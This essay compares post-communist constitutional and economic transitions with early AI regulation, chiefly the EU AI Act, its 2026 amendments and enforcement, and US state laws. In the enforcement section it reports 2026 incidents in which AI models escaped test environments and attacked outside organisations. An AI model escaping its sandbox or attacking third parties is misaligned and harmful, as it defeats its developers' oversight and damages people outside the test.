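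AI rules can also persist in the models themselves. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) describes "foundational imprints", early technical and governance choices that have lasting effects on later models. It gives the example of some Chinese models that refuse politically sensitive requests, which is consistent with China's content rules. A government could repeal such a rule in a day, but a model whose weights were already public would keep refusing until somebody retrained it.

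### What the old system left behind

In a chapter of Schönfeld's *Transformation der Wirtschaftssysteme in Ostmitteleuropa* (1993), the sociologist David Stark argued that post-communist governments would have to build new institutions with what remained of the old system, rather than design them from scratch. How communism had ended in each country would therefore affect what came next.

Stark compared the first privatization strategies of East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Hungary. He asked how each government valued its firms, whether it wanted citizens or companies to own them, and whether the new owners acquired them with money or through the positions they already held.

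East Germany joined a rich country with a strong bureaucracy, and a single trust agency, the Treuhandanstalt, took charge of selling East German firms. By May 1991 the agency had privatized 1,670 of about 7,000 firms, and 90 percent of these had gone to West German buyers. Hungary's communists had given managers considerable independence in the 1980s and then negotiated their way out of power. Hungarian managers reorganized many firms themselves and bargained with the state over who would own them.

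Stark later did field research in Hungarian firms and examined who owned the largest ones. In *Recombinant Property in East European Capitalism*, he described how old and new forms of ownership were combined, rather than one replacing the other. Managers split a state firm into smaller companies, and the parent firm, state banks and other firms each owned part of them. Old business networks thus survived under new legal names, and it was often unclear whether a company was public or private.

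Stark compared only four countries, so he could not separate the effect of how communism ended from the effects of their other differences. West German money alone might explain much of the German strategy. His account is more useful as a warning against predicting a reform's results only from its text. For AI, it implies that governments will extend the agencies and legal methods they already have, as the EU did when it based much of its AI Act on product-safety law. It also implies that those agencies will bring their old habits and contacts to the new task.

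### Postpone the constitution or settle it early?

The post-communist countries also had to decide how soon to make their political rules permanent. In 1993 Stephen Holmes, an American political theorist, argued that they should postpone adopting final constitutions. The drafters could not foresee what problems their countries would face, and they were competing for office under the rules they were writing. A temporary constitution would let them see how a presidency or a parliament worked in practice before committing to it.

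Holmes and Sunstein (1995), in *The Politics of Constitutional Revision in Eastern Europe*, turned this into advice about amendments. They recommended making constitutions fairly easy to amend, except for a minimal core of rights and institutions that could not be amended, and usually letting parliament complete the process without a referendum. They gave this advice "with some ambivalence", since in better conditions they would have preferred a sharper line between the constitution and ordinary law. But they thought governments had to adjust to rapid change and might ignore a constitution that did not let them.

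The opposing case resembles Balcerowicz's argument about extraordinary politics. Bruce Ackerman, an American constitutional lawyer, argued in 1992 that the chance to write a liberal constitution after a revolution soon passes, as the revolutionaries split into rival parties. Other scholars wanted constitutions that were hard to amend. They worried that presidents would expand their own powers, majorities would restrict minorities' rights, and investors would stay away if property rights could change with each election.

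*Missed Constitutional Moments and Real Constitutional Conflicts in Hungary 1989 v. 2011* (2022) also argues that delay does serious harm. If a country misses its chance to adopt a constitution based on broad compromise, activist courts or a single political force may complete the work later.

### Poland, Hungary and Russia

Poland came closest to what Holmes recommended. In October 1992 its parliament adopted an interim "small constitution", which set out the powers of the president, government and parliament but left the communist-era chapter on rights in force. President Lech Wałęsa then used ambiguities in the text to claim a decisive say over who ran the defence, interior and foreign ministries. The full constitution of 1997 removed that say and let parliament override a presidential veto with three-fifths of the votes instead of two-thirds. *The politics of constitutional amendment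 in postcommunist Europe* (Roberts, 2008) describes the weaker presidency as a reaction to Wałęsa's perceived abuse of his powers. After five years under the interim text, the drafters had seen how a president could use its ambiguities, which they could hardly have learned in 1989.

Hungary also began with an interim text. In 1989 the communists and the opposition negotiated changes that left little of the 1949 constitution except its name and its amendment rule, which let two-thirds of a single chamber change anything. Arato and Miklósi, in *Constitution Making and Transitional Politics in Hungary*, credit the process with avoiding violence and keeping either side from imposing a constitution. A coalition that held the necessary two-thirds tried to write a replacement in 1996 and 1997 but failed to agree, so the interim constitution became "de facto permanent".

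The Constitutional Court filled the gaps for several years, until new judges took a more cautious view of their role. Arato and Miklósi thought the constitution had weak public support, partly because the politicians who tried to replace it had made no attempt to involve or educate the public. They doubted that many people would defend it.

In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won about 53 percent of the vote and more than two-thirds of the seats. The earlier coalition had required four-fifths of parliament to agree on how to draft a new constitution, but Fidesz repealed that rule with its two-thirds majority. It then passed its own constitution in April 2011 without opposition votes. Changing the laws on many subjects now required a two-thirds vote, so a later government with an ordinary majority would have had to leave Fidesz's laws and appointees in place.

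In April 2026 Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 141 of 199 seats, eight more than it needed to amend Hungary's constitution. *Magyar's Constitutional Moment* (Sadurski, 2026) reports that Tisza won 70 percent of the seats with 54 percent of the votes, almost the same bonus that Fidesz had received in 2022.

Tisza began to use this power at once. A June amendment limited prime ministers to eight years in office and applied the limit retroactively, which bars Orbán from returning, according to *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026) by the Warsaw research centre OSW. In July the party added age limits for constitutional judges and threatened the president with removal, n-tv reported in *Ungarns Regierungspartei ändert Verfassung fundamental* (2026). On 3 December, Pester Lloyd's *Magyar kündigt gesellschaftliche Debatte über neue Verfassung an* (2026) reported that Magyar was opening a public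 debate on a new constitution. Sadurski notes that Magyar is using Fidesz's own methods against it, and leaves open whether this will be good for Hungarian democracy.

Early in its transition, Russia locked in rules that favoured one side. In September 1993 President Yeltsin dissolved a parliament that was resisting him, and in October the army shelled its building. In December, according to the official count, voters approved a constitution that his side had drafted. The constitution allowed the president to issue decrees and to dissolve the lower house if it rejected his choice of prime minister three times. Amending most of the constitution takes two-thirds of the lower house, three-quarters of the upper house and the legislatures of two-thirds of the regions.

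These hurdles protected the presidency from the opposition but did not restrain a president who controlled parliament and the regions. In 2008 Russia lengthened the presidential term from four years to six, and in 2020 it changed the term limits so that Vladimir Putin could run again. Some reformers had welcomed a strong presidency in 1993 because it could push their programme past a hostile parliament, but they could not reserve its powers for presidents who shared their aims.

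Russia might have become authoritarian under another constitution, and Poland's better process did not make its institutions safe. After 2015 the governing Law and Justice party lacked the votes to amend the constitution, so it used ordinary statutes to bring the courts under political influence.

Hungary's interim text lasted 22 years because nothing happened if politicians failed to replace it. South Africa's interim constitution of 1993 gave an elected assembly two years to adopt a final text and set out what would follow if it could not agree. The assembly finished in 1996. Poland replaced its interim text without such a deadline, so a deadline is not always necessary. But without one, a text labelled "interim" may stay in force until somebody has the power to replace it alone.

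### What 17 countries did with their amendment rules

Roberts tested the argument that constitutions should be easy to amend on 17 post-communist countries, using amendments from the adoption of each country's new constitution to about 2005. The average country amended its constitution once every two and a half years. Presidents did not generally use amendments to gain power. Croatia, Moldova, Armenia, Georgia and Ukraine weakened their presidencies, and 13 of the 17 countries changed their judiciaries, mostly to make courts more independent.

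Roberts also compared ratings of the less democratic countries before and after major amendments (those that changed at least ten articles). The rule of law improved in nine cases and declined in two. Economic freedom rose in seven and fell in three, which gives little support to the fear that amendments would endanger property. But many of these countries were becoming more democratic anyway, and he found that democratization led to larger amendments. The amendments may therefore have resulted from the improvement rather than caused it.

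Roberts concluded that political circumstances mattered more than the amendment procedure. Romania had one of the hardest constitutions to amend, yet a single amendment changed almost half its articles. But his figures do not rule out an effect of procedure. They imply about 40 percent fewer amendments for each step up a four-step scale of difficulty, though with so few countries he could not distinguish this from chance.

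His results are also weak evidence about the greatest danger. He cites another study, which found that presidential powers grew in nine of 23 post-communist presidencies, but his own count excludes all nine because each involved either an entirely new constitution or an undemocratic country. His data also stop before Fidesz won its two-thirds majority.

How a country drafts its constitution may matter as much as when. Partlett, in *The Elite Threat to Constitutional Transitions*, studied 21 post-communist countries and found that constituent assemblies and referendums often helped leaders claim a popular mandate and entrench themselves, while ordinary parliaments forced drafters to bargain. The difference may arise partly because countries with strong parliaments were already more pluralistic. And a parliament can't force bargaining if one party has enough votes to pass a constitution alone,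 as in Hungary in 2011.

### EU accession as an external anchor

The prospect of joining the European Union also protected most of the Central European countries against reversal. It was an external anchor, an outside commitment that rewards reform and penalizes reversal.

In 1993 the EU announced that the former communist countries could join if they had stable democratic institutions, a working market economy and the ability to apply EU law. From 1998 the European Commission published a yearly report on each candidate. Negotiators divided EU law into 31 chapters, such as competition and the environment, and a candidate had to satisfy the existing members on each one. The EU left Slovakia out of the first round of negotiations because of how Vladimír Mečiar's government treated the opposition. After Mečiar lost power in 1998, his successors caught up with the other candidates, and Slovakia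 joined in 2004 with its neighbours.

The political scientists Frank Schimmelfennig and Ulrich Sedelmeier (2004) found that candidate countries adopted EU rules mainly when the promise of membership was credible and the rules did not threaten the government's hold on power. The promise could outweigh public opinion. Roberts reports that Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovenia gave foreigners the right to own property, although many voters feared that rich Westerners would buy up the land.

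Sedelmeier found in 2008 that the new members had broken EU law less often than almost all the old ones in their first four years, even though the EU could no longer withhold membership from them. This may reflect the habits and specialised offices they had developed as candidates. But his figures came from official infringement cases, which count missing laws better than unenforced ones. Also in 2008, Gerda Falkner and Oliver Treib found that governments in four of the new members usually passed the required labour laws but then often failed to enforce them.

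Democratic institutions held up less well than technical rules. *The Assault on Postcommunist Courts* (Bugarič and Ginsburg, 2016) described a serious crisis of constitutional democracy less than two decades after the region's "return to Europe". According to the Cato Institute, Hungary had followed international advice in the 1990s and set up an independent council to protect its judges. The Czech Republic never set one up, yet it was Hungary's courts that later lost much of their independence. Even if a formal safeguard satisfies outside inspectors, few people in the country may be willing to defend it.

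The EU had weak tools against a member that backslid. It could suspend a country's voting rights only if all the other governments agreed, and Poland and Hungary promised to protect each other. Eurozine's *The decline of liberal democracy in Europe's midst* attributes Hungary's minor concessions to its economic difficulties rather than to European enforcement. Withholding money gave the EU more influence. It suspended about €6.3 billion of Hungary's funds in December 2022 and was still withholding some money over alleged corruption in June 2026, according to n-tv's *Magyar will "Orbans Marionetten" aus dem Amt jagen und neue Verfassung* (2026). We can't tell how much the lost funds contributed to Orbán's defeat.

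The EU could reward a country with membership only once. Market access would be a better anchor for AI rules, because a government can withdraw it whenever a company stops complying. But it would anchor companies more firmly than governments, since the government that controls the market can still weaken its own rules.

### Who should fill the gaps in a law

Legislators can also avoid locking in a bad rule by leaving part of it open, but then someone else has to decide what that part means. Katharina Pistor and Chenggang Xu, who had both studied the post-communist transitions, developed a theory of this choice in *Incomplete Law* (2003).

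Pistor and Xu start from the fact that no legislature can foresee every harmful act. A law may list specific acts and miss new ones, or it may use a general phrase, such as "reasonable care", whose meaning is open. Either way, somebody needs the power to extend the law to new cases, which Pistor and Xu call residual lawmaking power. This power matters more the faster technology changes, because more new cases appear.

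Courts and regulators use the power at different times. A court normally waits until somebody brings a case, often after the harm has happened. A regulator can write a rule, inspect a company or refuse a licence beforehand, but it may also stop harmless activity, and its inspections cost money even when nothing is wrong. Pistor and Xu therefore favour a regulator when the likely harm is large and officials can describe the dangerous conduct well enough to write rules about it. Otherwise they prefer to leave the gaps to the courts.

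Suppose 100 companies use a new technology and ten of them will cause harm. Lawsuits would prevent half the harm. A regulator would prevent all of it, but inspections would cost 2 per company and officials would block five harmless projects worth 10 each, for a total cost of 250.

| Harm per dangerous company | Harm left if courts fill the gaps | Cost if a regulator fills them | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
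| 20 | 100 | 250 | Courts |
| 50 | 250 | 250 | Equal |
| 100 | 500 | 250 | Regulator |

The theory fits Poland's securities commission, which used this power to define "honest trading". It also implies that a single AI law may need both courts and a regulator. A court can compensate someone whom hiring software treated unfairly, but it can do much less about a cyberattack whose damage exceeds everything the developer owns.

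The hardest cases are AI risks that might be very large but that officials can't yet describe well. In these cases, a regulator would have good reason to act early but no sound basis for detailed rules, which strengthens the case for starting with disclosure requirements.

### Expiry dates, reviews and adjustable thresholds

A provisional rule has an expiry date, a scheduled review or a simple route to amendment. The main difference is that if nobody acts, a rule with an expiry date lapses, while the others stay in force.

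| Tool | If nobody acts | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | The rule ends | Its defenders must win a new vote | Deadlock ends a good rule |
| Mandatory review | The rule stays | Legislators get new evidence | They ignore the evidence |
| Threshold a regulator can update | The old threshold stays | Correction does not need a new law | The regulator yields to pressure |

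Adjustable thresholds suit AI because quantities such as training compute change so fast. Suppose a law covers any model trained with at least as much computing power as today's largest, and the largest models use four times as much each year. After three years, they would use 64 times as much, and the old threshold may cover many ordinary models. But better training methods could also make a smaller model dangerous, so the regulator must be able to raise or lower the threshold. Schiff mentions a proposal for a law that names the relevant features, such as the amount of computation and the size of the data set, without setting a number for each.

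The EU's AI Act includes several tools of this kind. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) expects the Act to be hard to amend, but notes that the Commission can change certain key provisions through secondary legislation, and that technical standards and a code of practice supply much of the detail. The paper also favors open-ended standards over detailed rules meant to anticipate everything. Even so, the Commission proposed amending the Act itself in November 2025, little more than a year after it came into force.

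California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, takes a more modest approach. From 2027, a state agency must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of the models and developers it covers, but only the legislature can change them. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, a federal bill from the same year, would instead create temporary exemptions by letting AI companies apply for two-year waivers from federal rules, renewable for up to ten years in total. A company that had built its business on a waiver for ten years would have a strong reason to fight its end, so temporary exemptions can create lock-in just as temporary duties can.

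*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) cites the concern that prescriptive requirements may fix early assumptions about a technology in law. Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues go further in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) and argue that some legal uncertainty is necessary. A phrase such as "adequate accuracy" gets its meaning only when developers and regulators apply it to real systems, for instance in a sandbox, where a company tests a product under supervision. If officials define the phrase before then, they cannot use what the tests would have taught them. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues still want legal certainty in the long run.

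### Lobbying and investment

Critics of provisional rules object that every review gives lobbyists another chance. A large company can afford to argue its case every three years, while a small charity may manage it only once. In 1981, for example, the United States introduced a temporary tax credit for research. Congress extended it more than a dozen times, with companies lobbying for each extension, before making it permanent in 2015.

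But permanent rules attract lobbying too, and the Russian oil managers lobbied without waiting for a review date. If a rule has an expiry date, those who benefit from it must win a vote to keep it, whether the rule is weak or strong. An independent evaluation before each vote would make it harder for companies to be the only source of evidence, though somebody would have to pay for it.

Another objection is that uncertainty deters investment. Suppose a laboratory for testing AI models costs 150 to build, lasts ten years and earns 30 a year as long as the law requires outside tests. Under a permanent law it would earn 300. If the law expires after three years, the laboratory is sure of only 90 and earns the other 210 only if the legislature renews the law. Ignoring interest, its owner should build it if the chance of renewal is above about 29 percent. If the law ran for five years, the owner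 would recover the cost even without renewal.

A permanent law can also change, as Hungary's frequent amendments to its bankruptcy act show. Investors may prefer a rule that changes on known dates to one that could change in any legislative session. Legislators can also leave only the details open to revision, as Poland's securities law did.

Whether a rule should expire by default depends on which mistake would be easier to repair, losing a good rule or keeping a bad one. If a requirement to test models before release expired because the legislature was deadlocked, a developer could publish the weights of a dangerous model, and nobody could recall them. That requirement should stay in force until the legislature votes to end it, even though companies that profit from an outdated version could then block its replacement. Paperwork requirements for thousands of small companies can safely expire,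 because the legislature can restore them if they prove useful.

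## The EU AI Act: a comprehensive law adopted early

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024, is the clearest example of a comprehensive early regime. It has no expiry date, but almost two years later the EU postponed the Act's largest group of duties, six days before they were due to apply.

### Four levels of risk and a late addition

The Act mostly regulates AI by what people use it for. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans some practices, such as social scoring. High-risk uses, such as sorting job applications or scoring exams, are legal, but the maker must manage the risks, allow for human oversight and show before sale that the system complies. Chatbots and deepfakes mainly have to be recognisable as AI. The Act adds no new duties for most other software, such as spam filters.

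This was nearly the whole design when the Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. Each category depended on a system's intended purpose, but a large language model has no single purpose: the same model can write a poem, sort job applications or help a hacker. The proposal had no separate rules for the company that trained the model.

Governments noticed this gap before most of the public did. During 2022 the Council, which represents the member states, drafted duties for general-purpose AI. It adopted its position on 6 December, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The European Parliament wrote its own version in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding duties, partly to protect European start-ups such as Mistral.

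In December 2023, the negotiators agreed on binding duties for providers of general-purpose AI models. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The law presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission can change that number unless Parliament or the Council objects.

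The 2021 draft missed what became the most prominent form of AI 19 months later, as critics of early regulation would expect. The EU avoided adopting an outdated law partly because it legislates slowly. But it also already had a bill and could add a chapter to it in about a year, while a legislature without one would have had to draft a whole law.

### The parts that came late

The high-risk duties use general terms, such as "appropriate" accuracy, so companies need harmonised standards to know how to meet them. As the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, the Commission checks a finished standard against the law and then lists it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a listed standard is presumed to comply.

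Without a standard, a company has to choose its own tests. Suppose these cost €100,000, and there is a 60 percent chance that the standard will later require different tests at the same price. The expected cost is €160,000, and the regulator might reject the first tests in the meantime.

The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write these standards in May 2023, seven months before legislators agreed on what the law would require. Smith, in a newsletter on AI standards, attributes the delay to the complexity of the work, a tight timetable and the need for consensus within an unusually large and diverse committee. Some of the Act's requirements also had no counterpart in existing international work.

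| Part | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for quality management | 30 April 2025 | Usable from 14 October 2026, over 17 months late |
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | 2 May 2025 | Published on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late |
| National contact points | 2 August 2025 | Eight of 27 states had notified theirs by March 2026 |
| Guidelines on which systems are high-risk | 2 February 2026 | The Commission missed the deadline |

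The date on which the quality management standard became usable comes from Digital Policy Alert. The count of contact points comes from a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The missing contact points suggest that many governments were far behind, though a country without one may still have a regulator.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an "exceptional and temporary" shortcut. If the national members approve a draft standard at the consultation stage, the two bodies can publish it without a final vote and address the comments in the next version. This makes the standard somewhat provisional, and companies may have to change their tests when the next version comes out.

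The Act also relies on assessment bodies, outside organisations that check certain high-risk systems before sale. The same governments must approve these bodies, which also depend on the same standards. In the preamble to the 2026 amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), legislators acknowledged that standards, national authorities and assessment arrangements had all come late, which had made compliance harder than they expected.

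### The amendments of July 2026

The Commission proposed the amendments on 19 November 2025, and Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 came into force on 27 July 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the EU separated them from a larger package on digital law and fast-tracked them so that they would take effect before the August deadline. The rest of the package, including changes to data protection law, was still under negotiation.

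| Rules | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Chatbots identify themselves, deepfakes carry labels | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks, for systems already on sale | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | December 2027 |
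| High-risk systems built into products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on AI for sexual images without consent and child abuse material | None | December 2026 |

The Commission had proposed starting the high-risk duties six or 12 months after it confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Parliament and the Council removed this condition and kept only the dates. Nobody can now postpone the duties by delaying a standard, but if the standards are late again, the duties will start without them unless the EU passes another amendment.

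The regulation also changed some of the substance. Companies now have to support their staff in learning about AI, but no longer have to ensure that they understand it well enough. Smaller companies can submit simpler documents, and most rules for AI in machinery will move into the separate law on machinery. But Parliament and the Council added the ban on "nudification" apps, which the Commission had not proposed.

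They also strengthened the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It now has sole responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. For these systems it can inspect offices, seal records and impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover. This moved work from national authorities, many of which were not ready, to an existing regulator. The regulation also requires "adequate resources" for the office but does not specify an amount.

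The postponement will exempt some high-risk systems for longer than 16 months. Systems already on sale when the duties begin must comply only if their makers significantly change the design, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Suppose one company launches a hiring program in November 2027, and a rival launches a similar one in January 2028. The rival must comply immediately, but the first company can keep selling its program to private employers for years if it makes only minor changes. Software changes often, so many exemptions may end soon, but companies will have a reason to delay improvements or describe them as minor.

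### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. It can now restrict a model's sale and fine its provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Models on sale before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

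The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the office asked some leading developers how they protected their models from theft, how much access they gave to outside evaluators and how they monitored use after release. The office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Many had published little or nothing about their training data, although the law had for a year required providers of new models to publish a summary of it.

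The office faced harder cases that summer. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. The Commission was already talking to both companies before its powers took effect, Foo reported for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

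OpenAI and Anthropic both handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which drew on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been and how the companies had changed their safety practices. By 6 December it was still assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations to open in December or January.

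Whether the Act covers these incidents is uncertain, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission might treat them as failures to assess risks during internal research, but some lawyers doubt that the law extends that far. Pistor and Xu's theory of incomplete law describes this kind of gap. Legislators wrote the exemption before they had seen a model attack outsiders from inside a laboratory, so the AI Office, and eventually the courts, will have to decide what it means.

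The office is also still preparing its own procedures. The rules on time limits for fines were still a draft in October, according to Rijo (2026) in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*. Stan (2026) noted in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before the powers took effect.

### Did the law come too early?

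Critics see the postponement as proof that the EU regulated before it knew enough. In September 2025 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, called for a pause in the high-risk stage until its drawbacks were better understood. Raposo (2026) goes further in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, arguing that the high-risk rules are too demanding, that postponing them only delayed the problem, and that the July changes were "more cosmetic than real".

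Draghi's argument relies on option value, so its strength depends on what the EU can learn during the pause. The EU can't learn how the high-risk duties work in practice, because nobody has to follow them yet. Supervised trials in regulatory sandboxes could help, but the same amendments gave governments until August 2027 to open them, only four months before the first postponed duties apply. The delay will give the EU better standards and guidance, but perhaps not much evidence about whether the requirements are sensible.

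Supporters of the Act can reply that an early law gave the EU a regulator with real powers before the incidents of 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the change in August as a move from informal engagement to the power to compel. In an open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Future Society and other groups urge the EU to use all its powers, including removing models from the market. They also warn that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, which the EU needs more capacity to check.

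The amendments support part of this defence. Legislators corrected the timetable in about eight months and added a ban on a harm the original law had not covered. However, a law is easier to amend when a deadline is close and many companies want the same delay. Tightening the duties of powerful companies would be a better test of whether the Act is easy to correct.

I think each reading is right about a different part of the law. The high-risk duties cover thousands of companies and depend on dozens of authorities in 27 countries, and legislators adopted them before the institutions meant to apply them were ready. The rules for general-purpose models cover far fewer companies and have one main regulator, which spent a year working with providers before it could punish them. These rules took effect on time even though legislators had added them last.

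### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea also put most of its AI rules into one early law. The National Assembly merged 19 bills into the AI Basic Act, which passed in December 2024 and took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell users when a product relies on generative AI. They must also provide risk management and human oversight for "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care, hiring and loans. Developers have extra safety duties for models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold.

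The Korean law is less strict than the European one. It has no list of banned practices, and its highest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. It leaves many details to government decrees, which ministers can change without returning to the assembly. The government also announced that it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

To deal with the shortage of experience, the EU postponed its high-risk duties, while Korea let its duties begin on time and postponed the penalties. The Korean method should produce more information, because companies have to try to comply and officials can see where they fail. But companies have little reason to try hard when there is no fine, and a $20,000 fine might not matter to a large company even after the grace period. Because there are no penalties in the first year, Korea's record so far cannot show whether the law deters anyone.

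### How the record compares with the 1990s

The European record best fits the evidence on state capacity. Like Hungary's 1992 bankruptcy law, the high-risk rules relied on institutions that could not yet handle the work. The EU stopped before the duties took effect, so it avoided a flood of cases like Hungary's, but its institutions also missed the practice of handling them.

The Act's rules for general-purpose AI models fit the lesson from Poland's securities commission that a regulator with a narrow task and good access to information can start early. But it is too soon to say that the AI Office works as well as the commission did. The commission took about three years to show that it would punish a major broker. The AI Office has had its powers for only four months and has not yet fined anyone or ordered a model off the market.

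The evidence on Hellman's early winners is mixed. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause, not repeal. We would expect this from companies that profit from a half-finished regime, but also from companies that could not comply without standards. The EU also refused to pause the general-purpose duties and gave the regulator that enforces them more power, which we would not expect if the leading AI companies controlled the process.

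The prediction that a comprehensive early law becomes locked in has held up poorly for the Act's dates. But the risk categories and main requirements have changed little, and companies have hardly begun to invest in compliance. If such investment causes lock-in, it should appear after 2027.

What happens before December 2027 will help distinguish these explanations. If standards and authorities are late again, another postponement would point to weak capacity. If they are ready and companies still obtain a delay, Hellman's explanation would look much stronger, particularly if those companies' existing products are exempt. There are some signs of better preparation this time. In November 2026 the Commission published a draft form for assessing a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights, more than a year before anyone has to use it.

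## Step-by-step AI rules in the United States, Britain and China

The EU wrote most of its AI rules into one law and later changed the dates. The United States, Britain and China have mostly built their rules from separate measures, which should let each step draw on the results of the previous one. In Dewatripont and Roland's model, though, a gradual start is worthwhile only if the government looks at the first result before deciding on the second step.

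A government that passes one narrow rule and then loses interest can look, for several years, much like one that is deliberately regulating in steps. The signs of a real plan are that someone is responsible for collecting what the first step reveals, and that a known date or event forces a decision about the next one.

### California's second attempt

Congress has passed no general law on AI safety, so the American states acted first. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of academics for advice. Their June 2025 report favoured transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and in September Newsom signed SB 53, which requires roughly those measures. An earlier version would also have required outside audits from 2030,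 but legislators removed that requirement.

Other states copied California's law. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it close to California's text. Illinois's law then added outside audits. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the transparency provisions of the three laws are substantially identical, and that a federal draft of June 2026 repeats some of them almost word for word.

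This resembles China's practice of trying a reform in one province first, but the other legislatures copied California's text before they could see its results. SB 53 had been in force for five months when the federal draft appeared. Bullock reports that Elon Musk's company xAI had already complied by publishing a bare, general description of its precautions, and that California has no realistic way to demand more.

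Bullock predicts a different problem in Illinois, where AI companies will choose and pay their auditors. The state has no explicit power to write detailed rules for audits, so auditors may compete to cause their customers the least trouble. The audits had not begun when he wrote.

California comes closest to deliberate gradualism among the American cases. Newsom's veto led to a study, which led to a narrower law. A yearly review of the law's definitions will give legislators advice on changing it.

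### Colorado repeals a law it never tried

Colorado, by contrast, passed a comprehensive law early, though on a small scale. Its AI Act of May 2024 covered "high-risk" systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending. The Act gave developers and the businesses using their systems a duty of care to prevent discrimination, and required impact assessments and risk-management programmes.

The act was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators delayed it until 30 June, according to Lowenstein Sandler. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many technology companies feared the act would drive business out of the state. In April 2026 xAI challenged it in court, and the Justice Department joined the challenge, objecting in part that the act exempted algorithms meant to increase diversity. The act was the only state law named in President Trump's executive order on AI the year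 before, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

Both sides in the case then asked the court for a pause because the legislature might replace the act. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* reported that a magistrate suspended penalties. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement. According to Ropes & Gray (2026), it drops the duty of care and requires transparency, documentation and certain consumer rights when software "materially influences" an important decision. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the new act will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it.

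The new law may be better because it requires officials to write detailed rules, which Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* lists as optional under the old one. But Colorado did not learn this from experience, because nobody had to comply with the 2024 act. In the two years before it was replaced, companies could estimate their costs and complain about them, while job applicants whom the act would have protected had no case under it to point to.

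Colorado's outcome fits the J-curve better than Hellman's account of early winners, because the people who expected to lose from the law got it replaced before anyone had gained from it. The state made a broad commitment, postponed it and then withdrew most of it before trying it out, which is different from both gradual reform and simple delay.

### The fight over preemption

The federal debate has mainly been about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Republicans in Congress first tried to block state AI laws without putting much in their place. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). Republican leaders tried again that November (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

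Events in 2026 changed the argument by showing that a government may intervene in AI even while its legislature waits. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Bullock credits it with shifting opinion in the White House, which set up a voluntary programme to test new models' cyber abilities before release. Then, on 12 June, the administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use a related model, Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Officials may have been right about the danger, but they had no law written for such a case, so they used powers meant for other purposes and gave the company no hearing.

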